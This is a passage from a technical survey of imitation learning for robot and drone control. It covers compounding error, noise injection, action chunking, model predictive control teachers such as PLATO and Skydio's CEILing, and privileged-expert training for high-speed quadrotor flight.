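Like the T²ε bound, these bounds rely on exact matches, so they fail for continuous commands. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which the copy's average error falls to 1/n while the chance of an exact match remains zero. Rounding the commands to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can grow exponentially in the worst case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* is an attempt to limit that error.

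### Data from beside the path

The most direct remedy is to record the missing states. In the two-system example, a few recordings with p different from zero would reveal which expert the learner is watching. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that plain behavior cloning has a flight error that grows only in proportion to T if the expert's states at every step after the first are sufficiently spread out in all directions. Good pilots rarely supply such data. The result also requires the expert to stabilize the system, but the system needn't be stable by itself.

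Developers can create some of the spread by adding noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a procedure in which the expert chooses a command and the system executes it with a small random error but records it without the error. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviation, so the data includes the recovery. Only half of the runs include noise.

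For smooth systems and smooth experts, the squared error in flight is then at most about T/σ² times the squared error on the mixed recordings, up to a constant that depends on the system, where σ is the size of the noise. The noise does not have to push the system in every direction, because a copy's mistakes enter through the same commands as the noise. The deviations that the system amplifies most therefore also appear most clearly in the data.

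If every run contains noise, the recordings drift away from the path the expert would normally follow, and the copy can learn to drift too. In tests on a simulated two-legged runner, Zhang and colleagues found that at a noise level where recording the intended command as the label improved performance, recording the noisy command was catastrophic. With enough noise, their single round of data collection did about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds.

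### Executing several commands per decision

In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of commands, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy observes the state again. Although the robot cannot react in the meantime, the pause is useful in a system that is stable by itself, because deviations have time to fade before the policy can react wrongly to them.

Suppose a poorly chosen sequence first makes a deviation five times as large, after which the deviation shrinks by 20% per step. After eight steps it is smaller than it was at the start, so the next decision begins from a better position. If the initial growth were tenfold, 11 steps would be enough. The required sequence length rises only logarithmically with how much the system can amplify an error.

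Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the squared error in flight is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, where the constant does not depend on T. Their proof assumes that the system is exponentially stable in open loop and that the policy would stabilize some model of the system, not necessarily an accurate one. The robot also has to execute the chunk, because predicting 16 commands and carrying out only the first does not give this guarantee.

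In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, policies trained on 100 expert runs succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks. The same change was disastrous for the two-legged runner, which is unstable without constant correction.

Developers need to know which of these situations they are in. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes a check for individual states. The check adds an error to the command at that state, about as large as the trained policy usually makes, and measures whether the resulting deviation grows or shrinks over the following steps.

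### Policies that are random or abrupt

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a command through a series of small corrections. Developers usually choose these policies when the expert handles the same situation in different ways. In the simulation of system A, diffusion policies outperformed ordinary behavior cloning even though the expert always responded to a given situation with the same command. Adding chunks improved them further.

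Randomness can help because a policy that sometimes picks each possible reaction will eventually pick the right one. In the example where the unknown factor is 1.1 or −1.1, each random choice has a 50% chance of removing the deviation and a 50% chance of multiplying it by 2.2. The average can stay tolerable, but one attempt in 32 begins with five wrong choices in a row, which turn a deviation of 1 cm into more than 50 cm. For an aircraft near an obstacle, that one attempt may matter more than the average.

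An abrupt policy can do something similar without randomness by switching between the two reactions as the size of the deviation changes. Simchowitz and colleagues present these strategies as stylized examples and call their evidence for complex policies preliminary. They also prove that a broad class of random policies still does substantially worse in flight than on the data.

### Does chunking help for this reason?

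Chunking can provably limit compounding error, but that may not be why it works on real robots. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested another explanation. Human experts remember what they did a moment ago, whereas most robot policies receive only the last one or two images. When a policy imitates a pause, for example, two images don't show how long it has already waited. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may wait forever, but executing a longer chunk gets it through the pause.

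They trained diffusion policies on four simulated manipulation tasks and varied how many of 15 predicted commands the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number. With automated experts that used only information visible to the policy, success was highest when the robot executed one command at a time. On a furniture assembly task, adding hidden plans and pauses to the automated expert restored the advantage of executing more commands between observations.

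Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the automated expert without hidden behavior did best when it executed four commands at a time. From 200 demonstrations upward, more data changed the best number of commands only slightly, and three rounds of DAgger-style corrections also had little effect on it.

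Longer memory worked better than longer chunks when there was enough data. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four commands at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two images had to execute six commands at a time to reach 90.6%. On a real robot that shook a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with eight images and two commands per decision succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the best policy with two images. Twenty trials are too few to establish a difference of that size.

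These findings are compatible with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues show that chunking prevents exponential growth where it would otherwise occur. Zeng and colleagues find that such growth was seldom the main problem on their tasks. They suggest that the earlier tool-hanging result may reflect its small data set, or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Filtering out an expert's failures can make the remaining demonstrations depend on information the policy lacks.

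### Applying the results to a drone

None of these experiments involved a flying vehicle, so the following argument is inferred from the usual control layers. The closest published statement is a remark by Zhang and colleagues that when a fast low-level controller tracks position commands for a robot arm, the policy above it controls a system that is already stable.

For a drone, the answer depends on which layer receives the command. The table assumes the command has a small constant error, the lower layers work perfectly and there is no drag.

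| Command | Effect of a small constant error | Position error if it lasts twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Position | fixed offset | unchanged |
| Velocity | steady drift | 2 times as large |
| Attitude | steady sideways acceleration | 4 times as large |
| Single rotors | faster and faster rotation | 16 times as large, while the tilt is small |

Position commands fit the chunking guarantee best, while velocity commands fit it only in part. Once a velocity command is correct again, the flight controller removes the error in speed, but the drone stays displaced, so the position error does not fade as the theorem requires. With attitude or rotor commands, errors have time to build up during a long chunk, so a policy at these levels should react often, and chunking is more likely to hurt it.

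The errors in the table grow exponentially only if the copy reacts to them wrongly, which can happen at any level. For example, a velocity policy that responds to a 10 cm deviation by moving the drone back 21 cm leaves it 11 cm off on the other side. If it keeps overcorrecting in the same proportion, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 with each correction.

Quadrotors also differ from the systems in the proofs because engineers know most of their physics. Engineers may not know the exact mass, drag or delay, but they can exclude many of the possible dynamics that a learner without this knowledge would have to consider. The lower bounds are therefore best read as a warning against relying on recordings alone. They don't rule out methods that use a model of the vehicle to choose or check the policy.

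The findings of Zeng and colleagues may matter more than the exponential bounds for the forest drone, which swerved back into trees that had left its camera's view. Executing eight commands at a time might have prevented the swerve, but at 10 commands a second and 1.5 m/s, the drone would have flown 1.2 m without responding to new images, in a forest with a tree every 3 m. A longer memory would not have slowed its reactions.

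Noise injection suits drones at every command level because it works even when the vehicle is not stable on its own, as long as the expert stabilizes it. At rotor level, it is safer to collect the data in a simulator. However, the guarantee assumes a smooth expert, and Zhang and colleagues point out that model predictive control does not strictly meet that condition.

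## Predictive controllers and motion planners as teachers

A control algorithm that already flies the drone well can provide the labels instead of a human pilot. For quadrotors, developers often use model predictive control (MPC) or a motion planner that optimizes paths in a similar way.

### How MPC chooses a command

At every control step, MPC solves a small planning problem. It starts from the measured state x₀ (position, velocity, orientation and rotation) and uses a model f to predict how each command a changes the state. It then searches for the sequence of N commands with the lowest total cost:

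ℓ(x₀, a₀) + ℓ(x₁, a₁) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, a_N₋₁) + V(x_N), where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, aₖ)

Here ℓ is the cost of one step and V is the cost of everything after the last planned step. The sequence must also stay within limits, such as the maximum thrust. The controller applies only the first command, then measures the new state and solves the problem again (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*). With 20 steps of 50 milliseconds, it plans one second ahead but uses only the first 50 milliseconds of each plan. If a gust moves the drone, the next plan starts from the new position.

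The cost function determines how the drone flies. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used one for a simulated quadrotor that multiplied the squared errors in velocity and height by 1,000 each. It also penalized tilting, rotating and motor effort, and added 1,000 for each meter the drone came inside a set safety distance from an obstacle. The drone would turn at a tree because turning usually gave the plan with the lowest total penalty, even though no rule required it.

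The controller rarely has time to find the exact minimum. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (Sacks and Boots, 2022) describes a common shortcut, which is to shift the previous plan forward by one step and improve it from there. The result can then depend on the previous plan. If a tree is straight ahead, small changes may not improve either a plan to pass left or a plan to pass right, so the search stays on the side where it began. MPC can therefore give nearly identical states opposite labels, which makes it less consistent than it seems.

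### Why engineers copy it

One reason to replace MPC with a trained network is speed. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) timed both kinds of controller for a simulated quadcopter on one core of a server processor. MPC took 21.6 ms per decision on average, more than the 20 ms available at 50 commands a second, and its times varied widely (standard deviation 34.8 ms). The network took 0.36 ms, including a safety check, with almost no variation. Speed is now a weaker reason, though, because *NMPCM* (Nguyen, Walunj and colleagues, 2025) reports running full nonlinear MPC for quadrotors on microcontrollers, in simulation and on real hardware.

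The other reason is that the network can use different sensors from the controller it copies. MPC needs the drone's state and the positions of the obstacles, which engineers can supply during training from a simulator or motion-capture cameras. The network learns to produce the same commands from the images or distance readings recorded at the same moments. In flight it needs only the onboard sensors, and the engineers don't have to model how a scene produces a camera image.

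Distribution shift can still occur when the expert is a controller that can supply as many demonstrations as needed. Sacks and Boots trained a fast version of MPC to imitate a more thorough one on simulated robots. Behavior cloning worked poorly because the learner reached different states from the expert, so they switched to DAgger.

### PLATO: the teacher keeps control

DAgger would let the half-trained policy fly, which can destroy a real drone. PLATO leaves MPC in control throughout training but makes it fly somewhat like the learner. At each step, MPC looks for the controller π that minimizes

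J(π) + λ D(π ‖ π_learner)

J is the expected cost of the flight ahead, and λ sets the weight of the second term. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution departs from another:

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)] da

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and large when p often produces commands that are very unlikely under q. Both controllers in PLATO add random variation that follows a bell curve to their commands, so each has a distribution of commands. For a single command and two curves of the same width σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ², so doubling the distance quadruples the penalty.

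Suppose there is a tree ahead. The best command is 0.8 to the right, but the learner's is only 0.2. Near its minimum, the flight cost rises as ½h(a − 0.8)², where a larger h means that errors are more expensive. The command that minimizes the sum is a weighted average of the two:

a = (0.8h + 0.2k)/(h + k), with k = λ/σ²

Let k = 1. While the tree is far away and h is 0.25, MPC commands 0.32, which is close to the learner's command. Near the trunk, where h might be 9, it commands 0.74. The drone therefore drifts into positions that the learner's own flying would lead to, but MPC steers it out of them as the danger grows.

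At each step, MPC also solves a second problem that omits the penalty, and the computer stores that answer as the label. In both cases above the label is 0.8, whatever the drone did. The training data therefore pairs the kind of mistake the learner makes with the correct response. The penalty covers only the current step, because predicting the learner's later commands would require predicting its future camera images.

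With λ close to zero, MPC flies as usual and PLATO becomes behavior cloning, so the flights are safe but contain few of the learner's mistakes. With a very large λ, MPC reproduces the learner's commands and PLATO becomes DAgger with the learner flying alone. Kahn and colleagues started at zero and raised λ until the flights began to score worse on the task objective. A fairly broad range of values produced successful policies.

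### Tests in a canyon and a forest

Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO in two simulated environments. One was a canyon that turned by up to 45 degrees every half meter, with a target speed of 6 m/s. The other was a forest of cylinders with a radius of 0.5 m and an average spacing of 2.5 m, with a target speed of 2 m/s. The learner commanded the four motor speeds directly, using the drone's orientation and motion plus either 30 laser distance readings or a 5 × 20 pixel grayscale image. Each round of training used two minutes of flight. For each method, the researchers trained ten policies and flew each one 20 times after every round.

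PLATO averaged less than one crash per training round, similar to plain supervised learning, in which MPC flew without any penalty. DAgger crashed often once the learner took over a larger share of the flying. Handing over control more gradually reduced the crashes, but DAgger still crashed more than PLATO. PLATO's mean time to failure, the average flight time before a trained policy hit something, improved faster than that of the other methods and ended at least comparable to theirs. Some versions of DAgger eventually flew about as long, but they trained more slowly and crashed many more times.

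The difference was clearest when the scene changed from canyon to forest halfway through training. A learner that had seen only the canyon could not fly in the forest, so DAgger crashed many times. In PLATO, the learner's bad commands raised the expected flight cost, so MPC automatically departed from them.

These results favor PLATO as a way to collect data, but a crash every few minutes would still be expensive with a real aircraft. MPC also used the true state and obstacle positions, which are hard to obtain outside a laboratory. The paper left flights with a physical drone to future work.

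A policy trained on the exact state and a perfect local map flew much worse than the policy that used the sensor readings directly. The map contained enough information to choose good commands, but the relationship between the map and the commands was harder for the network to learn.

### What PLATO's proof assumes

Kahn and colleagues also prove a bound on the learner's cost. As in DAgger's bound, u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost. Let ε be the largest divergence between the learner and the expert's labels, and κ the largest divergence between the learner and the MPC that flies. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

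uT√ε + uT(T + 1)√(εκ)

If κ is about 1/T², the second term is about as large as the first, and the bound grows only linearly with flight time, as DAgger's does.

That condition is very strict. For a flight of 500 steps, κ would be 0.000004. If MPC's and the learner's commands followed bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, their averages could differ by at most 0.3% of σ, even in front of a tree. But MPC avoided crashes in the tests because it was free to depart from the learner near obstacles. The theorem applies to a teacher that follows the learner almost exactly, so it does not explain the low crash count.

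The proof also assumes that the expert recovers quickly from the learner's mistakes, as with DAgger, and that the learner matches the labels closely. Kahn and colleagues assume this close match for the states in the training data, but the second term relies on it in states that only the learner reaches, where it can't be checked against the data.

### Skydio's copy of its own planner

Kahn later worked on a commercial version of the problem as an intern at the drone maker Skydio in spring 2019. In *Deep Neural Pilot on Skydio 2*, Skydio describes a network that flies a drone to film a moving person or vehicle while avoiding obstacles. Skydio trained it on three hours of logged flights, with the motion planner in the company's autopilot as the expert.

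According to Skydio, standard imitation worked in easy scenes but generalized poorly to difficult ones. The company's explanation is that in open air, many paths avoid the obstacles and produce good video. The planner's chosen path therefore gives little information about which other paths would have been dangerous. Easy flying also makes up most of the data, so it dominates the average error that training reduces.

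Skydio's remedy, Computational Expert Imitation Learning (CEILing), uses the planner's objective to score the learner's errors. Suppose the planner passes a trunk at 1 m, and two learned paths each deviate by 0.5 m, one away from the trunk and one toward it. Both have a squared error of 0.25. But if the planner used the obstacle cost from PLATO with a safety distance of 1 m, the first deviation would add nothing and the second would add 500. CEILing also penalizes deviations that make the drone lose sight of the subject. *Imitation Learning in the Wild*, a short article about the project, reports that the developers raised the penalties further in crowded surroundings.

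CEILing requires an expert with an objective that engineers can evaluate, which a human pilot cannot supply. The objective can score paths that the planner never flew, so one recorded moment can give the network several examples of paths to avoid. That may be why three hours of flight were enough for a prototype.

The prototype followed its subject through lightly wooded terrain, but Skydio said the learned system did not yet outperform its production autopilot. The company's account gives no crash counts or success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much CEILing improved on standard imitation, or whether the objective or the heavier penalties helped more. Better scoring also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the logs came from flights flown by the planner, not the network.

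### Copied MPC in 2026

Computing labels has become much faster since then. In *WarpMPC*, Hose, Jeon and colleagues (2026) solved many MPC problems at once on a single graphics processor. They labeled 20 million quadrotor states in about two minutes, then trained a network with three layers of only 32 neurons each in another 1.4 minutes. On a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, the network commanded the thrusts directly and flew the drone to randomly chosen positions.

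Even 20 million labels cover the possible states thinly. A quadrotor's state has 12 values, so a grid with just four settings for each would need about 17 million points. The Crazyflie network could succeed with such data because it received the state instead of images and had no obstacles to avoid. The experiment shows that a tiny network can stabilize a real drone, which is a much easier task than Skydio's.

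In simulations by Clement and colleagues, imitation networks for a quadcopter succeeded in about 99% of episodes, but the same approach failed every time on a robot arm. The arm was at rest in all of its training states, so the training data had no examples of how to continue from a moving start. Across the quadcopter, the arm and two other systems, learned policies without a safety check broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes.

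To prevent such violations, the network proposes a whole sequence of commands, and a filter predicts the resulting path. The filter accepts the proposal only if the path respects every limit and its MPC cost is little higher than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise the drone follows the backup, which is the rest of the last accepted plan plus one safe final command. For this test, the network was trained on the MPC cost itself, without expert commands, which goes a step further than CEILing. With the filter, it completed every quadcopter episode without a violation.

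However, the simulated quadcopter behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted. Following the backup alone also succeeded in every episode, so the test was not hard. The filter's guarantee assumes an exact model, exact measurements and a safe plan at the start. For the quadcopter, it also requires a set of end states from which a simple controller is safe, and the researchers checked this condition only on samples.

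Alsmeier and colleagues instead design the teacher to tolerate the copy's errors. If the copy's commands never differ from the teacher's by more than a known amount, the MPC teacher can treat the difference as a disturbance and plan with wider margins. These margins grow quickly when the system amplifies errors. If errors grow by 10% per step, the margin after 10 steps is about 16 times the effect of a single step's difference, and after 40 steps it is about 440 times. They demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor.

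### What the copy inherits

A network trained to imitate MPC flies according to its teacher's model of the vehicle. If an engineer mounts a heavier battery, the MPC needs a new value for the mass, but the network generally needs new labels and retraining. Relabelling and retraining now take minutes for a network like the Crazyflie's, but a camera policy also needs matching images. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, describe a correction that avoids retraining. A small extra controller adjusts the network's command in proportion to the difference between the state predicted by the model and the measured state. They tested their architecture on a real pendulum, not on a drone.

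The copy also inherits the compromises in the cost function. In PLATO's forest, stopping from the target speed of 2 m/s would add 4,000 to the cost at each step, as much as coming 4 m inside the safety distance. The obstacle penalty keeps rising at the same rate after the drone enters a trunk, so the function penalizes a collision without ruling it out. Usually the lowest-cost plan is to steer around the tree. In a dead end, though, MPC could plan to fly into the obstacle instead of stopping, and an accurate copy would do the same. Developers still choose such weights largely by trial and error. *PILOT* set the MPC teacher's weights empirically and used a larger collision penalty for fixed-wing aircraft because they are less agile.

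Finally, the network can learn to ignore obstacles that its teacher failed to detect. Skydio's planner had trouble recognizing thin branches and telephone wires from a distance and sometimes had to dodge at the last moment. If the planner missed a wire that was visible in the network's camera image, the recorded command was to fly on. Skydio proposed letting the planner use later data from the same flight, such as where the subject went. If the drone saw the wire clearly a second later, the planner could relabel the earlier images with a path that stayed farther from it. A wire that the planner never detected would still be missing from the labels.

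## Fast flight learned from a planner with full knowledge of the scene

Skydio's planner could label only what its own cameras had detected. A simulator removes this limit because it stores the exact position of every surface, which a planner can read directly. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, trained a network to copy such a planner. A real drone using this network then flew through forests, ruins and a hangar at average speeds of up to 10 m/s, although the network had never trained on real data.

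This kind of teacher is called a privileged expert because it uses information the drone will not have in flight. Here the expert had an exact 3D map, the drone's exact state and as much computing time as it needed. The learner received only a noisy depth image, its velocity and orientation, and the direction to the goal.

### How the expert finds its trajectories

The drone's task is to follow a route, usually a straight line of 40 m, that ignores all obstacles and would end in a crash if flown blindly. From the drone's current state, the expert searches for good trajectories τ for the next second and gives each one a cost:

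c(τ) = ∫ [1000 C(d) + deviation from the reference path] dt

The deviation is a weighted squared error, and d is the distance to the nearest point on the map. C(d) is zero beyond 0.4 m and equals 4 − (d/0.2)² below that, where 0.2 m is the radius of a sphere that represents the drone. A trajectory that stays 0.3 m from a trunk for the whole second therefore receives an extra penalty of 1,750.

The expert assigns a trajectory with cost c a probability proportional to e^(−c), so lower-cost trajectories are more probable, and it draws samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm changes the current trajectory at random and always accepts the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δc, it accepts the change with probability e^(−Δc). Given enough samples, the search covers every way around the obstacles, so it does not get stuck on one side of a tree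 as MPC can.

The expert draws 50,000 trajectories in this way, discards all that collide and keeps the three with the best scores as labels. The labels therefore never include a path that hits something on the expert's map, whereas PLATO's MPC only penalized collisions. The search is far too slow to run in flight.

### Why the average of two good answers hits the tree

Suppose half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), with the same depth image each time. If the network's answer is y, its mean squared error is

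½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1

The minimum is at y = 0, which sends the drone straight into the trunk. If 70% of the demonstrations pass on the right, the minimum moves to y = 0.4, but the drone still hits the trunk, which extends 0.6 to either side. More data does not help, because the labels form two groups with the tree between them.

Loquercio and colleagues therefore had the network propose three trajectories at once, each a list of ten positions over the next second. Training minimizes what they call a relaxed winner-takes-all loss:

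L = Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢₖ ‖τᵢ − τ̂ₖ‖²

Here τᵢ is one of the expert's trajectories and τ̂ₖ is one of the network's candidates. The weight αᵢₖ is 0.95 for the candidate closest to τᵢ and 0.025 for each of the other two. In the tree example with two candidates and weights of 0.95 and 0.05, one candidate ends up at −0.9 and the other at +0.9, so both miss the trunk.

The small weights keep every candidate in training, even one never closest to any label. But with only two good answers, a third candidate that is closest to neither would be pulled equally toward both and end up at 0, in front of the tree. The network also predicts each candidate's collision cost so that the drone can recognize such a candidate. During training, the true cost comes from the exact map. Like Skydio's CEILing, this teaches the network about paths that the expert would never fly.

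In flight, software fits a smooth curve to each candidate, continuing the drone's current motion, and then picks the candidate with the lowest predicted collision cost. If several are within about 5% of the lowest, it picks the one that needs the least control effort, so the drone does not keep switching between sides of an obstacle. An MPC turns the chosen curve into thrust and angular rates. In simulated tests, a network that proposed only one trajectory performed worse.

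Loquercio and colleagues collected about 90,000 training samples in 850 simulated scenes filled with trees or simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. They used a cautious form of DAgger in which the learner flew only while the drone was within a permitted distance of a safe route. Otherwise, an MPC flew the drone along that route. The permitted distance started at zero and grew by 0.25 m after every 30 scenes, up to 6 m.

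### Why depth transfers better than color

A depth image stores the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The drone's camera calculates these distances from how far objects shift between two pictures taken side by side, since closer objects shift more. A tree trunk's depth image is much the same in sun or shade and with gray or brown bark, so a simulator can reproduce it without imitating light and texture.

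But the matching leaves gaps and noise in real depth images, especially on snow and dense vegetation, and a policy trained on perfect depth would have had no examples of these errors. Loquercio and colleagues therefore simulated the two pictures and ran a similar matching method on them, which produced similar errors. When they trained the policy on color images instead, its performance in simulation dropped significantly.

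*Deep Drone Acrobatics* (Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues, 2020) had already simplified the camera input for loops and rolls. Its network imitated a model predictive controller that had the drone's exact state, but the network itself received only motion measurements and the paths of distinctive points across the image. In simulation, a version that used raw images completed one maneuver in 80% of runs with the training background and in none with new backgrounds, while the version with tracked points always succeeded. On a real quadrotor, the tracked-point version completed each of three maneuvers in all 10 attempts, with accelerations of up to 3g. These flights were in open space, and the network could not avoid obstacles.

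They also argue mathematically that the performance lost between simulator and reality is at most a constant times the distance between the simulated and real distributions of sensor readings. They conclude that simplified inputs always transfer better, which is slightly overstated. Lowering the upper limit on the loss does not guarantee a smaller loss, and the argument leaves out differences in the motors and the air.

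### The 56 real flights

Loquercio and colleagues flew an 890 g quadrotor that did all its sensing and computing on board. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 5 m of its goal without crashing.

| Setting | Flights | Average speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests and snowy mountain terrain | 31 in total | 3 and 5 m/s | no crash |
| | | 7 m/s | 8 of 10 succeeded |
| | | 10 m/s | 60% succeeded |
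| Ruins, a train, buildings and other human-made settings | 19 | 3 to 7 m/s | no crash |
| Narrow gap in a hangar | 6 | 3 and 5 m/s | no crash |

If a crash is equally likely anywhere along the route, 60% success over 40 m means roughly one crash every 80 m. The forest drone of 2012 failed about every 40 m at less than a sixth of the speed, though in a different forest. The perfect scores don't rule out a substantial crash rate, because a drone that crashes on 15% of flights would still complete 19 in a row about one time in 20. The researchers also did not test at 10 m/s in the human-made settings, to avoid destroying the drone.

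Both failures at 7 m/s happened because the drone was rotating fast and obstacles came into view very late. At 10 m/s, most crashes occurred near openings less than a meter wide, where a single wrong command was enough to hit something. Air resistance, motor delays and a falling battery voltage also made the real drone behave less like the simulated one at this speed. The onboard computer needed 41.6 ms to turn an image into a plan, and the drone flew 42 cm in that time.

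At 10 m/s the expert itself often found no safe trajectory, so copying it more accurately would not have prevented all of these failures. Loquercio and colleagues explain that safe flight at this speed requires planning further ahead and making large changes of speed. Their software scaled every trajectory to a preset average speed, so the drone could not simply slow down before a thicket. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) cites a later policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that adjusts its speed to the surroundings.

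In the hangar, the drone started 10 m in front of a wall and 5 m to one side of a gap about 0.8 m wide. It flew through the gap in all six attempts. A commercial Skydio R1, following a person through the gap at about 2.7 m/s, stopped twice and crashed once in three attempts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had trained their network further for almost exactly this test, using 100 simulated walls with gaps 0.7 to 1.2 m wide and starting positions 10 m away and up to 5 m to the side.

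Scaramuzza and Kaufmann (2023) note in *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* that a policy of this kind stops learning once training ends, and that a different sensor or aircraft would require retraining in simulation or some other adaptation.

### Comparison with two conventional planners

In simulation, Loquercio and colleagues compared their policy with two planners that involve no learning, FastPlanner and Reactive. FastPlanner combines successive depth images into a map and plans a path through it, while Reactive uses only the latest depth image and chooses from a fixed set of maneuvers.

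In a forest with an average of one tree per 25 m², the learned policy and the two planners, FastPlanner and Reactive, completed every run at 3 m/s. At 10 m/s, the policy succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the planners in none. When the drone had to fly through a narrow gap, the policy always succeeded at speeds up to 5 m/s and succeeded in 8 of 10 runs at 7 m/s. FastPlanner succeeded in half the runs at 5 m/s and none at 7 m/s, while Reactive never got through. The planners tended to turn only when they were close to the wall, which was often too late.

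The learned policy also computed faster, but that explains only part of its lead. On the same desktop processor, it needed 10.3 ms per image, compared with 19.1 ms for Reactive and 65.2 ms for FastPlanner. For a drone that detects a pole 6 m ahead, the highest speed at which it can still swerve in time is roughly

v = 6 m / (image delay + computing time + time to tilt + time to move aside)

The image delay is 66 ms, and the drone takes 125 ms to tilt and about 243 ms to move 0.95 m sideways. With these delays, the speed limit is 13.5 m/s for the learned policy and 12.0 m/s for FastPlanner, so computing time alone cannot explain failures at 5 m/s.

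Noisy depth images made a larger difference. With perfect depth, all three methods avoided the pole at up to 5 m/s. With realistic depth, FastPlanner failed completely at 5 m/s and above because it needed two or three images to confirm an obstacle. The learned policy's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points, and only at 10 m/s.

FastPlanner's developers had demonstrated it only up to 3 m/s, so these tests ran it well above its intended speeds. *FlightBench* (2024), a later comparison of navigation methods, found conventional planners competitive with learned ones or better, particularly in energy use. At high speed, however, drones using conventional planners often overshot an obstacle before a new path was ready.

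### When the expert reacts to what the learner cannot see

The expert's complete map also has a drawback. Suppose a second tree is hidden behind the first, on the left in half the scenes and on the right in the other half. The expert passes the first tree on whichever side is free. The depth image is identical in every scene, so the learner again receives −1 and +1 equally often.

This time only one of the answers is right in any given scene. Keeping several candidates does not solve the problem, because the network cannot predict which of them will collide. More labels do not help either, just as they did not help the forest drone with trunks that had left its view. The drone should slow down or swing wide until its camera can see past the first tree, but the expert never demonstrates this because it already knows what is there.

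One remedy is a short planning horizon. Loquercio and colleagues limited the expert's trajectories to one second so that the learner could predict them from its sensors. At 3 m/s such a trajectory covers 3 m, and the camera may well show most of it, but at 10 m/s it covers 10 m and is more likely to pass behind an obstacle.

They also deliberately weakened this remedy. The expert's reference path was a collision-free route to the goal, calculated from the full map, while the learner was given a straight line. The labels therefore again depended on some information hidden from the learner. Without that route, the learner did about as well at low speed but worse at high speed. Early warning of dense areas seems to have helped more than perfectly predictable labels would have.

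### Teachers that take the learner's view into account

Another remedy is to change what the teacher does. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, trained the teacher by reinforcement learning and lowered its reward whenever the learner could not predict its command. At each step, the teacher receives

reward for the task − λ D(π_teacher ‖ π_learner)

D is the same KL divergence as in PLATO. But PLATO used this penalty only to change how the teacher flew during training and left it out of the labels. Here the penalty changes the labels, so the teacher avoids maneuvers that the learner cannot copy.

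In a small maze, for example, the teacher could tell safe path squares from deadly lava squares and took a shortcut through the maze. The learner could not follow because both kinds of square looked the same to it. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the maze instead, and the learner copied it successfully in every test.

Calculating the penalty directly would require a simulated camera image at every step, so Messikommer and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the learner's command from the teacher's inputs.

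In the next experiment, a simulated quadrotor flew among four pillars with a radius of 1.5 m. The teacher received the relative distance to every pillar, while the learner had a camera that could start out pointing in any direction. All teachers succeeded in more than 98% of runs. Learners trained by behavior cloning succeeded in 5% and those trained by DAgger in 8%, because the teacher often flew toward pillars outside the camera's view. Learners trained with the new method succeeded in 46% and learned to turn the camera in the direction of flight.

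Most of this improvement came without adapting the teacher. A version without the penalty, in which teacher and learner shared the last layers of the network, already reached 38%. Its results had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points over three training runs, so the further gain of 8 points is uncertain. Even the best learner failed in more than half of its runs.

### Learning with an event camera

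A normal camera blurs the image during fast flight. In an event camera, each pixel reports a change in brightness less than a millisecond after the change exceeds a threshold. Simulating these signals is slow because it requires video with a very high frame rate, so training with DAgger takes a long time.

In *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this work by using another stand-in. They simulated the event data once, for a million steps flown by the teacher, and trained the learner on it by behavior cloning. At the same time, they trained the stand-in to imitate the learner from the drone's state and a few obstacle distances. Then the stand-in flew in a fast simulator without a camera, and the teacher labeled the situations it reached. This corrected the final layers, which the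 stand-in shared with the learner.

They also gave the teacher little information that the student lacked. The teacher had only the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of ten directions ahead, rather than a complete map, and its reward favored pointing the camera where the drone was going.

The table gives results from ten simulated forests at each density. A flight succeeded if the drone covered more than 40 m without crashing or leaving the area.

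| Training method | One tree per 25 m²: success, mean speed | One tree per 20 m²: success, mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 80%, 8.53 m/s | 70%, 8.13 m/s |
| DAgger with simulated events | 30%, 6.66 m/s | 10%, 5.72 m/s |
| Behavior cloning, then DAgger with simulated events | 100%, 9.00 m/s | 90%, 8.47 m/s |
| Behavior cloning, then the stand-in | 100%, 8.76 m/s | 90%, 8.53 m/s |
| Teacher | 100%, 8.77 m/s | 90%, 8.60 m/s |

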